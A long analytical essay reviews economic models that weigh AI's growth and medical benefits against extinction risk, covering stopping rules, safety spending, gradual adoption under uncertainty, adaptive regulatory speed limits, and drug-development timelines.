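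American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption in Jones's paper is about $40,000, so a year of life is now worth roughly six years' consumption. If g is 10 per cent and d is 1 per cent, the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

The time this takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Jones starts with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(c/c₀), and it has to rise from 6 to 10. This requires consumption to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10 per cent a year. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. The planner therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer if humanity survives.

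Jones says his values for d are "completely made up". He chose 10 per cent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, since American output per person has grown by only about 2 per cent a year for 150 years.

### Doubting the growth

With logarithmic utility, the stopping rule gives T = 1/d − 6/g. The table shows T for different values of g and d. Only the 10 per cent rows are Jones's own.

| Growth a year (g) | Extinction risk a year (d) | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
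|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 8% | 1% | 25 | 7-fold | 22% |
| 7% | 1% | 14 | 2.7-fold | 13% |
| 6% | 1% | 0 | none | 0 |
| 10% | 2% | 0 | none | 0 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 80 | 55-fold | 33% |

Discounting Jones's 10 per cent growth rate by 20 per cent to allow for doubt lowers the accepted risk from 33 per cent to 22 per cent, and a 40 per cent discount lowers it to zero. When a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything is as bad as permanently losing 6 per cent of consumption, so growth below 6 per cent can't make up for it. Bostrom's result survived much heavier doubt because his promised life was 35 times as long as an ordinary one, while Jones's growth rate is less than twice the break-even rate of 6 per cent.

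With logarithmic utility, only the average growth rate matters, so doubts about whether AI will bring growth and doubts about who will benefit both amount to a lower average. An 80 per cent chance of 10 per cent growth, with no growth otherwise and the same extinction risk either way, counts as 8 per cent. If 10 per cent growth reaches only six people in ten and the others' incomes don't grow, the average is 6 per cent. At that rate the planner should never run the AI, even though total income would soon be growing at close to 10 per cent.

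The last row of the table shows one kind of doubt that applies to both AI's benefits and its dangers. Someone who thinks AI is only half as powerful as its advocates claim, for good and for harm, might halve both g and d. The ratio g/d stays at ten, so the planner stops at the same level of consumption and accepts the same total risk, but takes 80 years to reach that level. As with Bostrom's launch dates, an even chance that AI does nothing, good or bad, leaves the original plan unchanged. Jones observes that AI seems most dangerous in the same futures in which it raises living standards most.

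He also points out that poor people should be more willing than rich ones to accept the risk. On his logarithmic curve, a year of life for someone who consumes a tenth of the American average is worth 3.7 years of that person's consumption, so growth of 3.7 per cent would justify a 1 per cent risk. But that person's own income has to grow by that much. If AI raised incomes by 10 per cent a year in rich countries and by 3 per cent in poor ones, the poor would have reason to refuse a 1 per cent risk.

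### Diminishing returns to income

Under logarithmic utility, wellbeing rises without limit as people get richer, which strengthens the case for growth. Many economists use curves that flatten faster. The coefficient γ measures how quickly the curve flattens. It is 1 for logarithmic utility, and Jones also tries 2 and 3.

When γ is 2, Jones's utility function is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Wellbeing today is 6, and no amount of income can raise it above 7. With growth at 10 per cent and extinction risk at 1 per cent a year, the planner stops after 4.5 years instead of 40. By then, consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. When γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 per cent.

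Even infinite consumption doesn't justify taking much more risk when γ is 2. Jones considers a "singularity" in which AI makes consumption infinite on the day it is adopted, but carries a one-time risk of extinction. The highest risk worth taking is then 7.1 per cent. Infinite consumption raises wellbeing from 6 to 7, a gain that would justify a risk of one in seven if incomes otherwise stood still. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would eventually bring much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk. With logarithmic utility, a singularity would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

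Exaggerated growth forecasts matter much less if the returns to income diminish this steeply. The highest acceptable one-time risk of extinction is 4.9 per cent when AI raises growth to 10 per cent and 7.1 per cent when it makes everyone infinitely rich. The choice of γ, which sets how quickly the returns diminish, changes the answer more than most disputes about the economics of AI could.

### What lower mortality adds

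These figures leave out medicine. In Jones's fuller model, where adopting AI carries a single immediate risk, AI can also change death rates. Without AI, 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. If AI halves that rate, life expectancy doubles to 200 years, and the highest acceptable extinction risk rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent when γ is 3.

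Jones explains the jump by saying that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". A second car is worth less than the first, but a second century of life can be worth about as much as the first. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) says that each person "dies from cancer or dies from A.I." and that only the total risk matters.

The next table separates the promised medical benefits from the promised income gains, with γ equal to 2. The 29 and 4.9 per cent figures are Jones's, and the rest come from applying his formula to cases he does not calculate.

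| Chance that AI halves the death rate | Highest acceptable extinction risk if growth rises to 10% | Highest acceptable extinction risk if growth stays at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 3% |
| 0 | 5% | 0 |

Someone certain that AI will bring cures but no economic benefit should accept a 26 per cent risk of extinction, compared with only 5 per cent for someone certain of growth but expecting no cures. The case for taking large risks therefore rests mainly on medicine, unless the value of extra income falls only slightly faster than logarithmic utility implies as people get richer. A given chance of cures for everyone justifies the same risk as cures that are certain to come but reach only that share of people. Evidence that AI will raise productivity therefore adds little to the case for large risks, while evidence that new treatments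 will fail or won't reach patients weakens it a great deal.

The medical result also depends on whose lives the planner counts. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster, and the planner includes the extra people's wellbeing in the total. If the birth rate fell by the same half a percentage point as the death rate, the population would grow no faster than before, and the limit would return to 4.9 per cent even though each person would live twice as long. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives the underlying relation, in which the weight on humanity's future welfare shrinks each year by the death rate plus the extinction risk minus the birth rate. When births match deaths, the weight shrinks only by the extinction risk.

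To address a worry about population growth, Jones gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year and doubling their lifespans would justify an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent. But doubling lifespans also doubles the population in that example. A planner who cares only about how many people are alive and how well they live has no reason to prefer one long life to two short ones in succession, although the person living the life does. The medical argument is therefore strongest on the person-affecting view that Bostrom's model adopts.

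Population growth also explains why giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. For a singularity without cures, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, as expected, because more is at stake. With cures, it rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because the extra people multiply over a very long future.

Another limitation is that the planner must adopt AI now or never. The 29 per cent limit therefore comes from comparing extinction with losing the cures for good, a much greater loss than getting them late. Suppose instead that ten years of safety research would halve the risk, and that the same growth and cures would then follow. By Jones's formula, with γ at 2, adopting AI today would be better than waiting only if today's risk were below about 10 per cent. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. The forum post *‘The AI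 Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* added a pause to his model. A correction in August 2025 reported that some pauses are worthwhile, a result that an error in the code had hidden.

### Growiec and Prettner's stricter limits

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions. The phrase p(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. They build it from four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and that goals which began well go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄). Then

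p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, p(doom) is 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner think explosive growth also requires AI to arrive and take over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Doubt about p₁ or p₂ therefore lowers the chances of both explosive growth and doom, while doubt about p₃ or p₄ makes abundance more likely and doom less likely.

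They then ask how high an immediate risk of extinction a planner should accept if AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. With time discounting at 3 per cent, the planner should accept a risk of up to 45 per cent under logarithmic utility, but only 0.28 per cent in their preferred case, where the coefficient Jones calls γ is 1.5. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028 per cent, apparently by mistake, since the table gives 0.0028 as a fraction.) If AI instead brought certain extinction at a known later date, the planner in the preferred case should accept AI only if that date were at least 196 years away.

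Diminishing returns explain only part of the drop from 45 per cent to 0.28 per cent. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that level. When γ is 1.5, a year of life is then worth roughly 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's figure in their calculation raises the limit from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. Jones took his figure from values that policymakers use, so 0.28 per cent looks far too strict as an estimate of the risk people would accept for growth. Growiec and Prettner's calculation also leaves out lower individual mortality, which did most to raise Jones's limits.

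Growiec and Prettner's argument about delayed harm is harder to dismiss. Jones models a single risk that ends once humanity survives adopting AI, whereas they consider a danger that builds as the economy grows, such as pollution neglected by an AI that cannot be corrected. In their preferred case, the planner should never choose AI if the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption. Faster growth brings this danger sooner, so a sceptic who expects slower growth should also expect the danger to build more slowly.

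### Paying for safety

Doubt about AI's benefits has much less effect on the case for spending on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per person. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

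In Jones's baseline, the extinction risk is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending on reducing the risk can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which still leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

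Jones's case for spending to reduce extinction risk does not require AI to deliver any benefit. He counts only people now alive and uses the ordinary value of their lives, without adding any years or income from AI. Even at half that value, the best level of spending is 8.3 per cent of GDP. Doubts about AI's capability weaken the case more, because the best level in his model is zero if AI is too weak to pose more than a 0.1 per cent risk.

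In Growiec and Prettner's model, the promised benefits of AI raise the value of safety, because people have more to protect. With logarithmic utility and 3 per cent time discounting, removing a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 per cent of consumption every year if AI brings 30 per cent growth, and 71 per cent if it brings 5 per cent growth. An advocate who promises more growth therefore also has to accept that more spending on safety is justified.

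### Who decides, and how the risk accumulates

Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, rather than a planner, to decide when to stop. They think these people are unusually willing to take risks or may feel that competition leaves them no choice. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a game-theory model to show how competition could have that effect. In the model, firms in a market above a critical size race towards AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Persuading such firms that the benefits are smaller than they thought may not be enough to stop them, because they are already racing at an expected loss.

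Jones's constant yearly risk is open to a different objection. In his simple model, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so "40 years" measures an amount of progress rather than calendar time. Halving the speed of development would not change the total danger if each step remained equally dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates this danger per step from the danger of each month that a given AI system is in use. Slowing down leaves the danger per step unchanged and adds months of exposure to existing systems, so it makes people safer only if they use the extra time to learn how to reduce the danger.

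Economic growth might pay for that protection. The newsletter post *AI acceleration* quotes an argument that richer societies will spend more on safety and that new technologies such as vaccines reduce older dangers, so faster progress could lower the total risk. This would favour speed even for someone who cares little about income. But the argument requires that societies actually spend the money, and Growiec and Prettner put present spending on AI safety at close to zero per cent of world GDP.

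Gan models the learning directly, using a scenario based on judgements by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In this scenario, the last 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. In the alternative, a laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then follows the original development path. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for work that would have taken half of it a year earlier. It can keep using much of the rest for safety research.

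How well Gan's plan works depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The plan cuts the chance of losing control to 8 per cent when productivity is near the lowest level at which it can keep both the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling and the delay under a year. Customers then lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services, and all of the value over the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a version of the plan with smaller losses for customers needs 7.5 months of initial research and loses them 4.1 per cent of the five-year value. Customers who expect less from AI services have less to lose by waiting, but the research takes just as long.

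## Models in which waiting brings evidence

Bostrom and Jones treat the sizes of the benefit and the risk as known. In their models, waiting may lower the risk, but nobody learns anything that would change the decision. A real society that waits may find out that a danger was imaginary, or worse than expected, and can then choose again. The simple formula left out the value of being able to choose again, which is called option value. Option value makes doubt about benefits more important, because the smaller the benefit, the less society loses by waiting for evidence.

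### A two-year example

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of B a year for two years. It has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, in which case adopting it causes an irreversible loss of 30. Waiting a year would reveal whether it is dangerous.

Adopting now is worth 2B minus a fifth of 30, or 2B − 6. Waiting gives up the first year's benefit but avoids the possible loss. It leaves a four-in-five chance of collecting the second year's benefit, which is worth 0.8B. The two choices are equal when B is 5. Adopting now is better if B is 8, by 10 to 6.4, and waiting is better if B is 4, by 3.2 to 2.

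With the benefit halved to B = 4, the technology would still be worth adopting if the only alternative were never to adopt it. But the better choice changes from adopting it now to adopting it next year if it proves safe. The option value is the 1.2 that this choice adds.

The result depends heavily on how much people learn by waiting. If a year of study might miss a danger, then at B = 4 waiting is better only if the study would detect the danger at least 77 per cent of the time. If people can discover the danger only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting. They would face the same gamble a year later with only one year of benefits left, so they should adopt now or never, and adopting now is better whenever B is above 3.

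### Why adoption should be gradual

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Their model has three main assumptions:

- Every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster.
- The new technology may be heading for a disaster, such as a wave of disinformation or cyberattacks. Nobody knows whether one is coming, and if it is, its date is random.
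- When the disaster strikes, some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. They suffer damage from then on, in proportion to the technology's productivity.

A planner should move an industry to the new technology once

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

where μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back.

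Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Under the model's updating rule, μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. The planner adopts the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then in the others as μ falls. If every industry switched at once, many would be unable to switch back if a disaster came.

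Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. When μ halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much net damage in the next industry to switch, so a fall in μ from 4 per cent to 2 allows far more of the economy to switch than a fall from 20 per cent to 18.

### When faster growth means slower adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that promises faster growth can justify slower adoption. This happens when a disaster would do more damage in an industry than the technology's output there is worth. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 per cent a year. If the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, each unit of net yearly damage adds up to 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 units, over all future years. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the same unit adds up to 500, so getting stuck with the technology after a disaster does seven times as much harm. The future benefits are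 also much larger, but a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them, as Bostrom also argued in 2003.

The table shows how long adoption should take in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, where the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and a disaster would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output. They report full adoption after about 40 years with 0.6 percentage points of extra growth, and after almost 60 years with 1.8 points. The other figures come from applying their formula.

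| Extra growth from the new technology, percentage points a year | First industries switch | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | year 26 | year 42 | year 50 |
| 0.6 | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 0.9 | year 14 | year 33 | year 41 |
| 1.8 | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 |

Doubt about growth therefore has no fixed effect on the best pace. Someone who believes only half of a promised 1.8 points of growth should start five years later but finish 18 years sooner than if they believed all of it. If the promise is 0.6 points, someone who believes only half should take every step later.

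In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves more slowly also does less damage, so doubt about how fast it will improve lowers both the expected benefits and the expected harm. Doubt about the benefits alone always slows adoption. For example, if the technology adds 0.6 points of growth but produces a tenth less than its advocates claim, and a disaster would do as much damage as before, full adoption comes about seven years later. Faster growth can also slow adoption in the model, but it always speeds up adoption if the damage is small compared with the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman add, however, that a chance of large damage is a reason for a longer delay even when the expected damage is small.

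In this model, private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from the same disinformation that harms a democracy, so one of the most dangerous industries might be among the first to adopt. Taxing every industry at the same rate can slow adoption but cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that barring the most dangerous industries from using the technology until the risk has fallen can produce better results than letting firms decide for themselves.

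### When only use brings evidence

In the Acemoglu and Lensman model, evidence arrives at the same speed no matter how many industries use the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning that doesn't depend on use "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which evidence comes only from use.

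His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that a regulator discovers the harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted AI. The regulator therefore learns nothing if no one adopts it.

The two-year example shows the effect if the loss of 30 becomes a harm of 15 a year that stops when people stop using the technology. With a one-in-five chance of danger, the expected harm is 3 a year. If B is only 2, the expected harm exceeds the benefit in either year taken alone. But adopting the technology for one year, at an average net loss of 1, reveals whether it is safe. If it is, which has a four-in-five chance, people gain another 2 in the second year, adding 1.6 to the expected value. The trial year therefore produces an expected net gain of 0.6 overall.

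In Gans's notation, where b is the yearly benefit, d the yearly harm, μ the chance that the harm is real and δ the weight on the second period, full adoption is worthwhile whenever

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

The last term is the value of what the regulator learns. It can make adoption worthwhile even for a pessimist, who expects more harm than benefit.

If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use can lead an optimistic regulator to allow fewer uses at first and a pessimistic one to allow more. Suppose the harm of 15 continues in every use where people have already adopted the technology. At B = 4, the benefit exceeds the expected harm, and a regulator who could learn nothing would allow every use at once. A regulator who learns from use should allow about 73 per cent of uses in the first year and wait for evidence before allowing more. At B = 2.8, just below the expected harm,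 the regulator who could learn nothing would allow no uses, while the one who learns should start with about 46 per cent. Below about B = 2.6, it is better not to start.

The published version, Gans (2025), keeps the general conclusion that learning from use favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's summary for general readers, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, goes further and says there is no longer any reason to delay. That overstates the result, because an optimist facing irreversible adoption should still hold back some adoption.

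Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A short trial of AI in schools might show students losing motivation but end before the gains from personal tutoring appear. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial and cause harm only once many people use it.

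Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for speed does not apply to human extinction, because a regulator who learns of the danger from the extinction itself has no second period in which to act. People might still learn about a dangerous system by using a weaker one, and Bostrom's case for pausing after AGI arrives relies on a similar idea.

Regulators may have an option between full release and no release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system needs a limited trial, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. If a limited trial reveals almost as much as a full release, Gans's argument becomes a reason for the trial rather than for haste.

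### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and cannot undo earlier scaling. Both the firm and a regulator learn as the technology grows and as time passes, but the firm may learn more. It may also care more about success than society does, or less about harm.

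Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology at each date and changes as the regulator learns more. To find the cap, the regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself. In the irreversible example with B at 4, the cap would be 73 per cent of uses in the first year and rise to 100 per cent in the second if no harm had appeared. The firm may not exceed the cap and pays nothing for staying below it.

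They prove that no tax or other rule in their model gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the cap. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no rule can guarantee society more than it would get if the regulator steered the technology itself. If the firm always goes up to the cap, society gets exactly that result. If the firm stops below the cap, it has either learned bad news or decided to keep its options open. A firm that is keener on risk than society would stop there only when society also gains from the caution. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the firm knows or how greedy it is.

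Of the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This is useful because a firm that expects the regulator to give way has a reason to test the rule.

The guarantee is about the average result, so it doesn't rule out catastrophe. If a technology is dangerous and no warning appears, the cap rises and the harm happens anyway. The guarantee also assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap and has the right estimates of how much good or harm the technology would do at each scale. It therefore doesn't cover a regulator who believes inflated promises and so sets the cap too high. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap and how to monitor it.

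The paper's main model leaves out safety research, but the paper shows how to add it by letting a dangerous technology become safe over time. Waiting then gives people time to fix the danger as well as to learn about it.

### Not knowing whether safety research works

Gan, a different economist from Gans, considers uncertainty about safety research itself. Under his plan, development pauses for a year of safety research. In his model, this cuts the chance of losing control from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

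Gan says these figures only show what follows from the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not estimates. The Project judges, for example, that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits could cut the risk from 75 per cent to 40 per cent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce this reduction, each month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger.

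The results depend heavily on the inputs. If the dangerous last stage of development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, customers lose 43 per cent of the five-year value under the plan. The productivity of safety research matters even more. Before knowing how productive that research will be, Gan's regulator has to promise both a ceiling on the monthly danger and a delay of at most a year. The plan can meet both limits if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the figure in the scenario. Below 57 per cent, no rule can meet both.

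If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse. One rule Gan tests caps the computing power used to make AI more capable, so that development takes 30 months instead of 18. When safety research is useless, the cap raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points because people spend longer exposed to each dangerous system. Early evidence about whether safety research works could therefore be as valuable as evidence about the danger.

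Gan lists the lost services and the avoided risk without converting one into the other. We can roughly compare them by assuming that a loss of control would also end the services. At full speed, customers would have about a 25 per cent chance of receiving the full five-year value. Under the plan, they would have a 92 per cent chance of receiving 87 per cent of it, or 80 per cent on average. Even customers who care only about the services would therefore do much better under the plan.

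Doubt about the value of AI services does not affect this comparison, since it lowers both figures in the same proportion, but doubt about the risk does. If the risk is lower throughout, the two choices are equally good when the full-speed risk is about 14 per cent. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, which would still favour the plan, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent, which would not. The calculation leaves out human life and services after the fifth year, both of which favour the plan.

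### Learning that the benefits are smaller

None of these four models lets society discover that a safe technology is less useful than promised. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the planner knows how fast the new technology will improve. Gans also treats the benefit as known, and cites studies in which AI made workers more productive, especially less skilled and less experienced ones. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a technology is either good, so more of it is always better, or bad, so more is always worse. Evidence can change the probability that the technology is good, but not how much good a good technology does. Gan assumes that the quality of AI services rises tenfold over the dangerous stage, whatever policy the regulator chooses.

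This omission matters because an uncertain benefit can justify waiting when a certain benefit with the same average does not. Take the two-year example again with an irreversible loss, and suppose that waiting reveals nothing about the danger. If the benefit is certain to be 4 a year, adopting now is worth 2, so there is no reason to wait. If the benefit instead has a one-in-four chance of being 16 a year and is otherwise zero, the average is still 4 and adopting now is still worth 2. But if waiting a year reveals whether the benefit is real, people can adopt the technology only when it is. Waiting is then worth a quarter of (16 − 6), or 2.5, which is more than adopting now.

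In the simple comparison of speed and delay, doubt mattered only by lowering the average expected benefit. Once evidence about benefits can arrive, the spread of possible outcomes around that average also matters. Two people who expect the same average benefit can choose differently because one expects a reliable small gain and the other expects either a breakthrough or nothing.

Evidence about benefits is useful only if adopting the technology could still cause harm or loss. If the year of waiting also showed for certain whether the technology was safe, learning about the benefit would add nothing, because people could adopt a safe technology and lose nothing if it turned out to be useless.

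Doubt about the benefit can also favour trying the technology, if only use shows whether the benefit is real. Suppose again that the harm is reversible and averages 3 a year, and that use reveals nothing about the danger. If the benefit is sure to be 2 a year, the technology is not worth using. If there is instead a one-in-four chance of a benefit of 8 a year, and otherwise none, the average is still 2, but a trial year is worthwhile. The trial year loses 1 on average. If the benefit proves real, a second year gains 8 − 3 = 5, and if not, use stops. The trial is therefore worth 0.25 × 5 − 1 = 0.25 overall.

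Whether doubt favors waiting therefore depends on what people doubt. Laboratory work and clinical trials can show whether a therapy works before doctors offer it widely, so doubt about feasibility is often a reason to wait for results. Doubt about how many patients a therapy will reach is harder to settle in advance, because prices, clinics and patients' habits affect that number only once the therapy is on sale. That kind of doubt is a reason for an early, limited release, if the release is reversible. A regulator can withdraw a drug that disappoints, but may be unable to withdraw a superintelligence that produces fewer cures than its developers promised.

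## The promise of a century of medical progress in a decade

Bostrom's model assumes that superintelligence cures ageing on the day of its launch. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) promises less, predicting that "powerful AI" will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Amodei explains how he reached this prediction, so it is easier to check.

### The prediction and the reasoning behind it

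Amodei's five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, directs laboratory experiments and runs as millions of copies. The AI-designed drugs now in trials came from much weaker systems, so their results can't refute his prediction. But these drugs do show how quickly a good idea gets through laboratories, hospitals and regulators, which his timetable also depends on.

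He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come ten times as often. The same few people often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

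Amodei predicts no more than a tenfold increase because he accepts that there are limits to what intelligence can do. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and some experiments can't begin until others have produced results. Good data are scarce, living things are hard to predict, and the law requires clinical trials. He expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles, but only gradually.

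Some of his specific forecasts go further than the trends he bases them on. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 per cent or more, and notes that cancer death rates have been dropping by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and a 95 per cent fall would take almost 150 years. He also expects the human lifespan to double to 150, and calls this "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. But he acknowledges that this rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and that the next doubling would require drugs that slow ageing. The twentieth-century rise is therefore weak evidence that lifespans will double again.

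Demis Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, has a bolder goal but no settled date for it. In a March 2025 funding announcement from Isomorphic Labs, he described the mission as "one day solving all disease". A month later, ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* (2025) reported him as predicting that AI could do it within a decade. In February 2026 he told Fortune that he expected a "new golden era of discovery" after a transition of 10 or 15 years, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*. That forecast was about science in general, so it does not strictly revise the one about disease. Feedbagel's *Google DeepMind CEO claims goal of "solving all disease"* (2026) reports that he again said "one day" at Google's 2026 developer conference. Other people still associate him with the ten-year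 date, as in the introduction to an interview by Nickson (2026), *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)*.

### From target to patient

Work on a new medicine usually starts with a target, such as a protein that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on the target and test the best ones in cells and animals. Phase I trials then give the drug to a small number of people, mainly to see whether it is safe. Phase II trials check for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it on enough patients to convince a regulator. Even after approval, a medicine may take years to reach most of the people who need it, as HIV medicines did.

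So far AI has mainly shortened the search for a molecule. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that, across 22 candidate drugs, Insilico Medicine took 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a candidate. This usually takes two and a half to four years, so Insilico saved between one and three years.

The remaining steps take much longer. A journal review, *AI in Drug Discovery*, puts the usual time from choosing a target to the first human trial at three to six years. For cancer drugs, the three phases of trials then take 10.8 years on average, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, and fewer than 5 per cent of candidates get through all three.

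A cancer drug that works takes 15.3 years to complete Phase III, with 4.5 years for the work before trials (the middle of the range) and 10.8 years for the trials. If AI eliminated the work before trials, the drug would complete Phase III 4.5 years sooner, a saving of 29 per cent. Even this overstates what AI could save, since that work includes safety tests on animals.

Doubling the success rate of trials would help patients by reducing the number of failures that come before a success. It would make no difference to a drug that was going to succeed anyway. Suppose one new candidate for a particular cancer enters trials each year, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of working. On average, 19 failures will enter trials before the first success does. If the chance doubles to 10 per cent, the average falls to nine.

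| What changes | Years before the first candidate enters trials | Average further years before a successful candidate enters | Years in trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 19 | 10.8 | 34.3 |
| Work before trials takes no time | 0 | 19 | 10.8 | 29.8 |
| Trial success doubles to 10% | 4.5 | 9 | 10.8 | 24.3 |
| Two candidates enter trials each year | 4.5 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 24.8 |
| Trials take one year | 4.5 | 19 | 1 | 24.5 |
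| Work before trials takes no time, trials take one year and one candidate in three succeeds | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Doubling the success rate brings the medicine forward by ten years, more than twice as much as instant discovery does. The advantage is largest for diseases where most drugs fail. Across all diseases, regulators approve about 12 per cent of the candidates that enter trials, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. By the same calculation, doubling that rate would save 4.2 years, slightly less than instant discovery would.

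The fourth row shows how faster discovery could do more than save time. If designing a molecule becomes cheap, companies can try more of them, and doubling the number of attempts is worth almost as much as doubling the success rate. But the extra trials would still need patients and funding, and the industry already spends about $140 billion a year testing drugs in people. Extra candidates also help less if they all act on the same target, because they will all fail if that target turns out not to affect the disease.

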